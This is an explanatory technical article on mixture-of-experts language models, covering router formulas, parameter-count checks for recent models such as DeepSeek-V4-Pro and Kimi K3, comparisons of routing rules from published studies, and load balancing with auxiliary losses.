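# Mixture-of-Experts Language Models: Routing, Sparsity, Capability and Oversight

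## What a mixture-of-experts model is and how to read its specification

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the network has learned. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the model's size roughly doubles the computation per token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, layers contain many subnetworks called experts, and a small learned function called the router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

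A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter that must be stored to run the model, while the active count includes only those that process a given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the company's largest model. The total roughly determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computation each token takes, so a single figure for the model's size is incomplete.

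### From one feed-forward network to many

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic structure. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a width of 7,168. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. Then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of intermediate values, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width. The layer adds the network's output to the network's input.

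Feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters in a large dense transformer, about 90 per cent in Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. That makes them the natural place to save computation. An MoE layer usually leaves attention unchanged and replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, which have the same shape but separate parameters.

The router is tiny by comparison. In its usual form it is a matrix with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the token's vector gives one score, or logit, for each expert. Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest, which then do no work for that token. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a single-author survey written with help from the AI coding tool Codex, gives the standard formula for the layer's output:

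$$y = x + \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here x is the token's vector, K is the set of selected experts, E_i(x) is what expert i produces from x, and g_i is the weight on that expert. The weights come from the scores s through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{s_j}}$$

DeepSeek-V4 computes its scores with a different function but still uses the weighted sum. Many models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token. The model adds their outputs to the sum without using the router. The experts that the router chooses among are called routed experts.

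### One token through four experts

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, k is 2, and the router gives a token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -1.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 12.12. Dividing each by the sum gives softmax weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03.

Top-2 selection keeps experts A and B, so C and D do not run for this token. The weights of A and B add up to 0.83, so the layer renormalises them by dividing each by that total. A's weight becomes 0.61 / 0.83 = 0.73, and B's becomes 0.22 / 0.83 = 0.27. A softmax over only the two selected scores gives the same answer, which is why the formula above needs only one step. If the vectors had two entries, and expert A produced (2, 0) while expert B produced (0, 4), the weighted sum would be about (1.46, 1.08). The layer adds this sum to the token's vector and passes the result on.

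The weights change smoothly with the scores, but the selection can change abruptly. If C's score in this example rose from 0.99 to 1.01, C would replace B and the layer's output would jump. During training, C and D learn nothing from this token, because an expert that did not run receives no correction. An expert that the router rarely selects early on can remain rarely selected, so developers need some form of load balancing, which keeps the number of tokens per expert roughly even.

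### Where the design came from

The mixture-of-experts idea predates the transformer by a quarter of a century. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues proposed adaptive mixtures of local experts, which combined several networks with a gate that learned how much weight to give each one for a given input. Around the same time, Hampshire and Waibel trained a related system with six experts to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. Five of the experts each ended up matched to one speaker. The sixth speaker had no expert of his own, so the system used a blend of the experts for the other three men. In these early systems every expert usually ran on every input, so adding experts increased the computation proportionally.

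In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues avoided that computation with a layer that ran only the k top-scoring experts, adding random noise to the scores to help spread the load. Capacity could then grow with the number of experts while computation grew with k. Google's GShard built the layer into a transformer in 2020. By Li's account, it sent each token to two experts and trained a multilingual model of more than 600 billion parameters on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Switch Transformer sent each token to only one expert, which reduced traffic between chips but meant that it could not combine experts' outputs.

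The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. The model had eight experts per layer and used two for each token. It added little to the algorithm, but it showed that a conventional MoE could work as a general-purpose model that anyone could download, fine-tune and run. In 2024, DeepSeekMoE divided each layer's capacity into many small experts instead of a few big ones, which is called higher granularity. It also added shared experts, which process every token and hold common knowledge so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it.

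Finer granularity increases the number of expert combinations available in each layer. With eight experts and two selected, a layer has 28 possible pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a direct descendant of DeepSeekMoE, selects 6 of 384, which allows about 4.3 trillion different sets per layer. Fewer models have adopted shared experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 128 small experts per layer and selects eight, with no shared expert.

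### What the names suggest and what the model does

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, though its name suggests eight models of 7 billion each, or 56 billion in total. The eight experts are feed-forward networks inside each layer, and they share the model's single set of attention parameters and its vocabulary table. The router in each layer selects two experts for each token separately, so a token may go through experts 3 and 5 in one layer and experts 1 and 8 in the next. Expert 3 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 3 in another. Alibaba's naming is more helpful because "235B-A22B" gives both the total parameter count, 235 billion, and the active count, 22 billion.

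The router chooses experts for each token in each layer based on that token's vector, not on the subject or task. The word "expert" misleadingly suggests a specialist in chemistry or French whom the model consults when the subject comes up, and news coverage tends to reinforce this picture. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes the 256 experts of one model as "specialized sub-networks", and CIOL's *Amazon's Ergo Explained* describes an MoE model as activating parts of its network "depending on the task". Developers don't assign subjects to experts. Ordinary pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next token and discourages uneven use of the experts, without labels for subjects such as chemistry.

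DeepSeek-V4 shows that experts need not be chosen by subject. In its first three MoE layers, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's identity number alone, so the same word-piece goes to the same experts whether the text is a poem or a tax form. Experts can still come to respond to different things, as Hampshire and Waibel's did, but any such division results from training and has to be measured. The nearest thing to a planned division of labour is the split between shared and routed experts, which separates common from occasional knowledge rather than one subject from another.

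*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "expert" in a second sense, to mean a complete model deliberately trained as a specialist. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate versions of the whole model for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and then taught a single model to imitate them. These experts have nothing to do with the router.

### Working out the sizes from a specification

A published specification usually contains enough detail to recompute most of a model's total parameter count and a good part of its active count. Doing this shows where the parameters are and catches errors in second-hand figures.

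DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, all with experts, and a width of 7,168. Each layer has 384 routed experts and 1 shared expert, and the router selects 6 of the 384. The intermediate width of each expert is 3,072. Current experts generally contain three matrices, where the older feed-forward network had two: a pair that each take the vector from 7,168 entries to 3,072, one of them acting as a gate on the other, and a third that takes the product back to 7,168. One expert therefore holds

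3 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 66.06 million parameters.

Each of the 61 layers has 385 experts, counting the shared one, and each expert has 66.06 million parameters, so the experts contain 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses 7 experts per layer, again counting the shared one, which gives 7 × 61 × 66.06 million, or 28.2 billion, active parameters. The other 21 billion or so of the 49 billion active parameters are outside the experts, mostly in attention. The router in each layer has 384 rows of 7,168 numbers, or 2.75 million parameters, which is less than a twentieth of the size of one expert.

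Li states the same sum as a general rule, in which the number of active parameters is approximately the dense part, plus k/N of the routed part, plus the shared part, where N is the number of routed experts per layer. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, k/N is 6/384, or 1/64. The routed experts contribute 24.2 billion active parameters and the shared experts 4.0 billion, which again gives 28.2 billion.

The smaller model in the series, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, makes a tighter check because DeepSeek rounds its total less coarsely.

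| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 43 |
| Model width | 7,168 | 4,096 |
| Expert width | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Experts per layer (routed + shared) | 384 + 1 | 256 + 1 |
| Parameters per expert | 66.1 million | 25.2 million |
| Parameters in all experts | 1.55 trillion | 278 billion |
| Published total | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters in the experts that one token uses | 28.2 billion | 7.6 billion |
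| Published active size | 49 billion | 13 billion |

Flash's published active size implies that about 5.4 billion parameters are outside the experts. Adding those to the 278 billion inside the experts gives 283.5 billion, which matches the published 284 billion to within rounding.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* model card lists 70 layers, but the first is dense, so only 69 contain experts. With a model width of 6,144, an expert width of 2,048 and 384 experts per layer, the experts account for 1.00 trillion of the stated 1.02 trillion parameters.

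The specification of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can lead to a larger error. Its model card gives an attention width of 7,168, with 896 experts per layer and an expert width of 3,072 across 92 MoE layers. The calculation that worked for DeepSeek would put 5.4 trillion parameters in the experts, but the whole model has only 2.8 trillion. The discrepancy comes from the "Latent MoE Dimension 3584" listed in the same card. A matrix compresses each token's vector to half its width before the routed experts process it, and another matrix expands their combined result afterwards. With 3,584 in place of 7,168, each expert has 33 million parameters and all of them together have 2.72 trillion, which fits within the model's total.

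The check can also catch bad data. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 256 routed experts and eight selected. At 66 million parameters each, 257 experts in each of 61 layers would hold 1.04 trillion parameters, more than half a trillion short of the real total. The blog also makes the common mistake of giving the model's "sparsity" as 3.1 per cent, which is its activation ratio for parameters (49 billion out of 1.6 trillion). Sparsity is one minus that ratio, or about 97 per cent. The activation ratio for experts is only 1.6 per cent (6 of 384), because the parameter ratio also includes attention and the shared expert, which run for every token. Papers use all three measures, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

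Automatic parameter counts can also be wrong. The Hugging Face page for Amazon's *Ergo*, released on 1 December 2026, shows 598 billion parameters, although Amazon states 1.1 trillion. The default download stores most weights in 4 bits, and the site probably counts stored bytes, each of which holds two such weights. The file size shows which figure is right. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reports that the 16-bit version takes up 2.22 terabytes, which is 1.11 trillion parameters at two bytes each.

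### Current models

Headlines tend to give only the total, as in Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Both sizes are public for the models below. The figures for DeepSeek, Kimi and MiMo come from their developers' documents, and those for AMD's small Instella-MoE come from AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE*. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives Ergo's expert counts. CNA reported Meta's figures for the open version of Muse Spark on its release on 15 October 2026. The figures for Arcee AI's Trinity Large come from The Decoder's article.

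| Model | Total | Active | Active share of parameters | Routed experts selected per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | Kimi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1T | 55B | 5.0% | 8 of 256 | Mint |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.02T | 42B | 4.1% | 8 of 384 | Xiaomi |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816B | 42B | 5.1% | – | CNA |
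| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 400B | 13B | 3.3% | 4 of 256 | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 4.6% | 6 of 256 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | 16B | 2.8B | 17.5% | 6 of 64 | AMD |

T stands for trillion and B for billion, and the percentages are calculated by division. Kimi K3 and Instella-MoE have two shared experts per layer, Ergo and the DeepSeek models have one, and Xiaomi lists none. The table will go out of date quickly. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has already replaced it in the benchmark comparisons that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo.

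Every large model in the table uses between 3 and about 5 per cent of its parameters per token, but other models can fall outside this range. Amazon describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which mixes transformer layers with layers of another kind, as having 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion, or 10 per cent, are active. Ergo has the same number of active parameters and twice the total. The two models need roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token, but Ergo needs about twice the memory if both store their weights at the same precision.

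### What closed developers do not disclose

All of this depends on the developer publishing a specification, and developers have not done so for most of the leading commercial models. Within a single model family, Meta has published figures for one version and withheld them for others. When it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it did not make the architecture or code public, according to Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg. For the later version 1.1, *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a page on the small reference site systems-analysis.ru, reported that as of July the layer count, width and any method of routing tokens to experts were also undisclosed. Outsiders could not say with confidence whether the model was an MoE. The figures of 816 billion and 42 billion that Meta gave in October describe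 the version it released for download and may not apply to the hosted one.

When developers don't publish a model's specification, outsiders estimate it. The blog Digital Applied puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1.8 trillion parameters with 110 billion active, and labels the figures as rumour inferred from the model's speed and its behaviour through OpenAI's programming interface. Speed is weak evidence because it also depends on the hardware, the numerical precision and how many users share a machine. Price is weak evidence too, since it depends on the seller's margin. The same blog got the expert count wrong for a model whose developer had published it. OpenAI does disclose such details when it releases weights. Its open model GPT-OSS-120B has 128 experts per layer and selects four, according to Li. Anyone who runs downloaded weights needs those numbers to build the network, but a customer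 can use a hosted model without them.

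## Choosing the rule that assigns tokens to experts

For a batch of tokens, the router's scores form a table with a row for each token and a column for each expert. An assignment rule selects cells from this table, and each selected cell sends that row's token to that column's expert. Each token should go to experts that score highly for it, and each expert should process a similar share of the tokens, since an idle expert wastes memory and an overloaded one delays the others. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both aims into one optimisation problem, which is to choose the cells with the highest total score while selecting the same number in every row and the same number in every column. Solving this exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tokens, so practical rules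 enforce one of the two conditions and approximate or drop the other.

### Ranking the experts or ranking the tokens

In token choice, the model ranks the experts in each token's row and keeps the top k, as in the worked example of the previous section. The route depends only on the token's own vector, and every token gets the same number of experts. The rule does not even out the number of tokens in each expert's column, so token choice needs a separate balancing mechanism. In the table of current models, every model with a public expert count selects a fixed number of experts per token.

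In expert choice routing, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, the model ranks all the tokens in the batch for each expert and assigns that expert the highest-scoring ones until its quota is full. Every expert therefore processes the same number of tokens. A token can be assigned to several experts, one or none, so computation varies from token to token.

The problem is that later tokens affect how earlier ones are routed. Suppose an expert has a quota of two tokens, and the text is "The bank was" followed by either "steep" or "closed".

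| Last word | Score of "The" | Score of "bank" | Score of "was" | Score of last word | Tokens the expert processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steep | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | was, steep |
| closed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | bank, was |

The first three tokens and their scores are identical in both cases, but the expert processes "bank" only if the last word is "closed". The model has to predict that word at "was", where attention in the next layer can detect whether the expert changed the vector of "bank", which is a clue to the answer. Training rewards the model for using this clue, but it isn't available when the model generates text because the last word doesn't exist yet.

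Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 calculation by DeepSeek researchers in which a model with nine MoE layers and an eighth of its experts active could leak more than 50 bits per token. Sixteen bits are enough to identify one entry in a vocabulary of 65,536. The leak per token shrinks when an expert ranks many tokens together, because its selection depends on future tokens only through one cut-off score. A cut-off stored in 16 bits carries at most 16 bits of information, however many tokens it applies to.

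Sun and colleagues measured the effect on cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (lower is better). When they ranked about 2,000 tokens at a time, the loss was 2.874 in training but 2.910 in evaluation, where the model could not use future tokens. When they ranked about 512,000 at a time, the losses were 2.840 in training and 2.843 in evaluation. An evaluation loss well above the training loss is therefore a warning sign in expert-choice training.

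Another fix is to rank only the current tokens of different texts against each other. This preserves the causal order within each text, but it makes one user's output depend on which other requests share the machine, which is inconvenient and raises a privacy concern.

### A threshold for each expert

Sun and colleagues replace the ranking with a cut-off carried over from earlier batches. Each expert i has a threshold c_i and processes every token whose score for that expert exceeds it. After each training batch, the threshold moves slightly towards the score that would have filled the expert's quota exactly:

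$$c_i \leftarrow \beta\, c_i + (1-\beta)\, r_i^{(q)}$$

Here q is the quota, r_i^(q) is the q-th highest score for expert i in the batch, and β is 0.999. With 16 experts, an average of one expert per token and a batch of 524,288 tokens, the quota is 32,768. If the threshold is 1.200 and the 32,768th highest score in the new batch is 1.300, the threshold moves to 1.2001. The threshold reflects roughly the last thousand batches, or about 500 million tokens, so no single token shifts it noticeably. During generation the threshold stays fixed, and each token's route depends only on its own vector.

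The load is then balanced only on average. During training, Sun and colleagues kept each expert's load between 0.5 and 1.5 times its quota, though they seldom had to enforce these limits. The threshold also takes time to settle, so they used expert choice for the first 4,000 steps.

Their larger test model had 2.4 billion parameters, of which 0.56 billion were active, with 16 routed experts and one shared expert in each MoE layer. They trained it on 11.2 billion tokens of educational web text. CORE, in the last column, is the average score on a suite of language tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores about zero.

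| Rule | Tokens ranked or balanced together | Loss | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model of the same active size | – | 2.751 | 20.43 |
| Token choice with a balancing loss | 32,000 | 2.687 | 22.31 |
| Expert choice | 256,000 | 2.621 | 24.98 |
| Expert threshold | about 500 million | 2.620 | 25.14 |

Threshold routing reached a loss 0.067 lower than token choice and matched token choice's final loss with 1.6 times fewer training tokens. Compared with the dense model, token choice lowered the loss by 0.064 and threshold routing lowered it by 0.131, so changing the routing rule about doubled the benefit of using experts.

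That is a big effect for a change to so small a component, and there are reasons for caution. The token-choice baseline selected one routed expert per token, while the current models in the earlier table select between 4 and 16, so the advantage may be smaller against token choice as developers now use it. The results also don't include a spread across repeated runs. The CORE scores in particular look noisy. At a smaller size, two token-choice runs with almost the same loss (2.893 and 2.892) scored 17.98 and 15.89.

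The different pool sizes are a less convincing explanation. In the smaller model, token choice had a loss of 2.898 when balanced over 512,000 tokens, no better than without balancing, while threshold routing reached 2.844.

In the threshold model, the average number of experts per token was highest for tokens of medium difficulty and fell for the hardest ones, so letting the number of experts vary does not always give harder tokens more computation. In one mathematical passage, punctuation and numerical results received more experts than common content words.

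Other methods also vary the number of experts per token. Top-p routing adds experts until their combined softmax weight passes a preset share. With a share of 0.8, the token in the previous section's example would use two experts, because A alone has 0.61 and A and B together have 0.83. LongCat-Flash, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Meituan, includes "zero-computation" experts, so a token routed to one of them needs less computation.

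### Fixed routes from the token's identity

Hash routing assigns experts using only the token's ID, so later tokens cannot affect the routing of earlier ones, and the routing rule needs no training. However, a token goes to the same experts regardless of context.

DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing only in its first three layers, where DeepSeek-V3 had dense feed-forward networks. This is probably because vectors in these layers contain little context, so a learned router would have little to use besides the token's identity. Sun and colleagues kept their first layer dense for a similar reason, but hash routing lets DeepSeek put experts in its first layers. DeepSeek-V4 also drops DeepSeek-V3's limit on how many machines one token's experts could occupy, which gives the learned routers in later layers more choice.

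### Turning scores into weights

Besides selecting experts, a router has to convert their scores into weights. DeepSeek-V3 used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-s)), which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V4 uses the square root of softplus:

$$\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{s})}$$

This is also positive and also treats each score separately, but it has no upper limit. Under softmax, by contrast, raising one expert's score lowers every other expert's share. Applied to the four scores of the earlier example, the functions give:

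| Expert | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Square root of softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| D | -1.0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Weights of A and B after renormalising | | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.56 and 0.44 |

All three functions rise with the score, so they rank the experts identically and select A and B. Only the weights differ, and for moderate scores the sigmoid and the new function give nearly the same weights. A model that adds balancing biases after this step can select different experts.

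The sigmoid and the square root of softplus differ at high scores. If two selected experts score 10 and 5, the sigmoid is close to 1 for both and weights them almost equally. The square root of softplus gives the first expert 59 per cent of the weight, and softmax gives it 99 per cent. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at high scores, so training can barely adjust them. At a score of 10, its slope is about 0.00005, compared with 0.16 for the square root of softplus. That may be why DeepSeek switched, but it gives no reason in its description of the architecture.

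The closest controlled evidence concerns other functions. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) trained matched one-billion-parameter models with softmax and with three alternatives that can give an expert a weight of exactly zero. Softmax had the lowest validation loss, 3.232, but the alternatives were close, at 3.240 to 3.244.

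In these two-expert models, each alternative drops the second expert when the gap between the top two scores reaches a fixed size, which is 2 for 1.5-entmax. In the softmax model, 7.8 per cent of the gaps were at least that large, so 1.5-entmax applied to the same scores would have dropped the second expert in those cases. But when the router was trained with 1.5-entmax, its scores were closer together and it kept both experts for 99.95 per cent of tokens. A function's behaviour on fixed scores is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour after training, and the same caution applies to the table above.

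The choice had one clear practical effect, which appeared when Brogueira and colleagues ran the trained models with eight experts per token instead of two. The softmax model's loss rose by 0.58. With sparsemax, one of the alternatives, loss rose by only 0.02 because sparsemax gave most of the extra experts no weight.

### Why selection is hard to train

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the parameter changes. The weights in the expert mixture have useful gradients. The selection doesn't, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selected set as it was, and at the boundary the output jumps. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the gradient of the loss C with respect to the score of expert j:

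$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_h C \cdot (E_j(x) - h) & \text{if } j \text{ is selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here h is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, and the formula assumes softmax weights over those experts. It compares each selected expert's output with h and raises the scores of experts that move h in a helpful direction.

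In the earlier example, A produced (2, 0), B produced (0, 4), and their weighted sum was (1.46, 1.08). Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 1 with the first entry of h and does not depend on the second. The gradient for A's score is 0.73 × (2 - 1.46) = 0.39, so training lowers that score. The gradient for B's score is 0.27 × (0 - 1.46) = -0.39, so training raises it. Expert C might have produced (-3, 0), which would have helped more than either, but C did not run, so the gradient for its score is zero.

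With k = 1, the selected expert's output is identical to h, so the formula gives zero even for that expert. A top-1 model therefore has to weight its expert by a value it does not renormalise.

A balancing loss sends a gradient to the scores of unselected experts. But Yoon and colleagues point out that this gradient depends only on loads and router probabilities. It can direct more tokens to an underused expert, but it contains no information about which tokens that expert would have handled well.

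One approach is to make the routing differentiable. ReMoE, published in 2025, replaces top-k with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An expert runs if its score is positive, and its score is also its weight, so the weight rises from zero when the expert becomes active and the output no longer jumps. An adjustable penalty on the weights keeps the number of active experts down. ReLU removes the jump but solves only part of the gradient problem, because it is flat below zero and an expert with a negative score still gets no gradient from that token.

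Dense gradient estimates give the router a gradient even for experts that did not run. Running all 384 routed experts in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro layer would give exact gradients but take 64 times the routed computation. An estimate keeps the normal forward pass and, only when computing the router's gradient, uses a stand-in for the output of each expert that did not run, such as a running average of its past outputs. Every score then gets some gradient with little extra computation. The stand-in is crude because an expert's average output over past tokens is a poor predictor of its output for the current token.

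### How often trained routers choose badly

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the missing signal harms finished models. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems that the models had written. For each token, they replaced the router's selection in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same number of experts, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts, and recorded the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

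In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice made almost no difference for the 79 per cent of tokens that the model predicted confidently. It mattered more for the 7 per cent that Yoon and colleagues call fragile, where the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability of 50 per cent or less. For these, the router's selection was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time. It gave that token a probability of 40.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent for the best alternative. Three other open models showed gaps of 11.8 to 24.9 percentage points.

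The 20-point gap overstates the loss from bad routing, because the best of 33 attempts will beat a typical one even if the differences are random. Some fragile tokens were also lucky guesses that happened to lie on a path to the right answer, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. The ranks are more informative. On these tokens, the router's selection ranked hardly better than a random one would. It came first 0.8 per cent of the time and in the top ten 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 and 30 per cent for a random selection.

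To test whether the model could learn to use better routes, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, to favour the better alternatives. The retrained models solved slightly more competition problems when allowed several attempts. The researchers present this as proof that an improvement exists, which is fair given how small the changes were. On the original solutions, the retrained router's choices for fragile tokens ranked higher than before, but the average probability of the next token in that group fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent.

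The weights that the router gives the selected experts have a similar weakness. *Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) kept the selected experts fixed in OLMoE, a small open model, and changed only their weights. The expert the router scored highest was the most useful of the eight in 17.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. A small add-on that learned new weights cut the loss by 0.19 on Wikipedia text but by only 0.005 on general web text, although it was trained on equal parts of both. Much of the gain on Wikipedia may come from adapting to its style.

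### How much the rule matters

If routers choose this badly on hard tokens, a better rule should improve the model, and Sun and colleagues' result suggests that it does. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Their routers matched tokens to experts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction. They compared five versions that differed in how a token moved through the experts. Some selected 12 experts at once, while others selected a few, updated the token's vector and selected again. Over 15 runs, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) stayed between 33.93 and 34.72.

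Converting their perplexities into loss puts the studies on one scale.

| Comparison | Difference in loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax against three sparse alternatives | 0.008–0.012 | Brogueira and colleagues |
| Best against worst of the 15 cosine runs | 0.023 | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
| Best cosine run against a frozen random router | 0.032 | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
| Standard linear router against best cosine run | 0.035 | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
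| Best cosine run against hash routing by position | 0.060 | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
| Expert threshold against token choice | 0.067 | Sun and colleagues |

On this scale, the two results conflict less than their conclusions do. All five cosine versions use token choice with a fixed number of experts. None ranks tokens for each expert or lets the count vary, which is the change Sun and colleagues tested. Most of the linear router's advantage came from its size, since a cosine router with as many parameters closed two-thirds of the gap. The hash result is weak evidence about DeepSeek-V4 because it came from a single run and the hash used a token's position in the text instead of its identity.

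The cosine models in the equifinality study also gained little from having many experts. A dense model with the same active computation reached a perplexity of 34.49, with a loss only 0.016 higher than the best cosine run, and it beat both the random router and the hash. The trained models did depend on their experts, since switching them off in the best cosine model raised its perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. But if selecting from 1,024 experts is barely better than using one small fixed network, differences between selection methods may be small for the same reason. Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about models with billions of parameters.

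In *MoE Routing Testbed*, a study from Amazon, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) warn that routing methods often perform alike in small models and then behave differently in large ones. They built a test with a known good answer, using Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. A reference router sent the half of the tokens most typical of a language to experts reserved for that language and left the rest to learned routing. It reached a lower loss than every learned method they tried. Sending all tokens, including digits and punctuation, to experts reserved for their language gave the worst result.

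On this evidence, a developer has little reason to spend time choosing between variants of token choice, provided that the router learns and has enough parameters. Moving from token choice to thresholds is the one change with a large measured benefit, and it is worth testing against a baseline that selects several experts per token. Adopting it for a large model would be premature, because the largest model tested so far has 0.56 billion active parameters, about a ninetieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Falke and colleagues found that the number of tokens over which a model balances its experts matters more than the balancing method, and they checked this at larger scale, going from 270 million to 9.6 billion total parameters.

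## Keeping the experts evenly used

Token choice sends every token to its highest-scoring experts, regardless of how many other tokens are going to the same ones. Without correction, most tokens usually end up at a few experts, which engineers call routing collapse.

Collapse is a feedback loop. When training starts, the router's parameters are random, so a few experts score slightly higher than the rest. Those experts process more tokens and receive more corrections, so their outputs become more useful. The router's gradient raises their scores, which brings them still more tokens. The experts left out get no corrections and fall further behind. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, trained models with 32 experts per layer and found that they came to use only some of their experts without balancing, but kept every expert in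 use with it.

The Kempner Institute's *Aux loss and balancing*, a page of documentation for training software, calls starved experts "dead parameters". These experts still take up memory. If the learned routers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent tokens to only 96 of the 384 experts in each layer, about 1.1 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters would go unused.

Uneven use also wastes processor time. Suppose four processors hold one expert each, and a batch of 1,000 tokens splits 700, 100, 100 and 100. The layer can't finish until the first processor has handled its 700 tokens, which takes 2.8 times as long as an even split of 250 each. On average, the processors are busy 36 per cent of the time.

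### A penalty for uneven use

The oldest common remedy adds a second term, the auxiliary loss, to the loss that training minimises. Its usual form comes from Switch Transformer:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i \, p_i$$

E is the number of routed experts in the layer. The load f_i is the fraction of the router's selections that went to expert i, and p_i is the average probability that the router gave to expert i, whether or not it selected that expert. The coefficient α sets the penalty's weight relative to the language-modelling loss, and Omi and colleagues used α = 0.01 in their baseline.

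For example, suppose a layer has four experts and top-1 routing, with f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying each expert's f by its p gives 0.42, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Multiplying that sum by the number of experts gives 1.84, before scaling by α. If the experts were used perfectly evenly, every f and p would be 0.25 and the result would be 1.

The loads are counts and have no useful gradient, so training treats them as constants and the penalty acts through the probabilities. Its gradient with respect to p_i is αEf_i, which is 2.8α for the overloaded expert and 0.4α for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the busiest expert's probability down hardest, and the others rise because the probabilities add up to one.

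### How the penalty can hurt the model

If α is too small, the experts stay unevenly used. Too large an α makes the model worse at predicting text, because the penalty pushes the router to spread tokens evenly regardless of which expert suits each one.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts*, found that the auxiliary loss helped one small model trained on Wikipedia text and hurt another. It lowered test perplexity from 35.55 to 34.95 in an ordinary MoE, but raised it from 33.71 to 34.49 in a variant with an added momentum term. The differences and the dataset are small, but they show that balancing the experts doesn't automatically improve the model.

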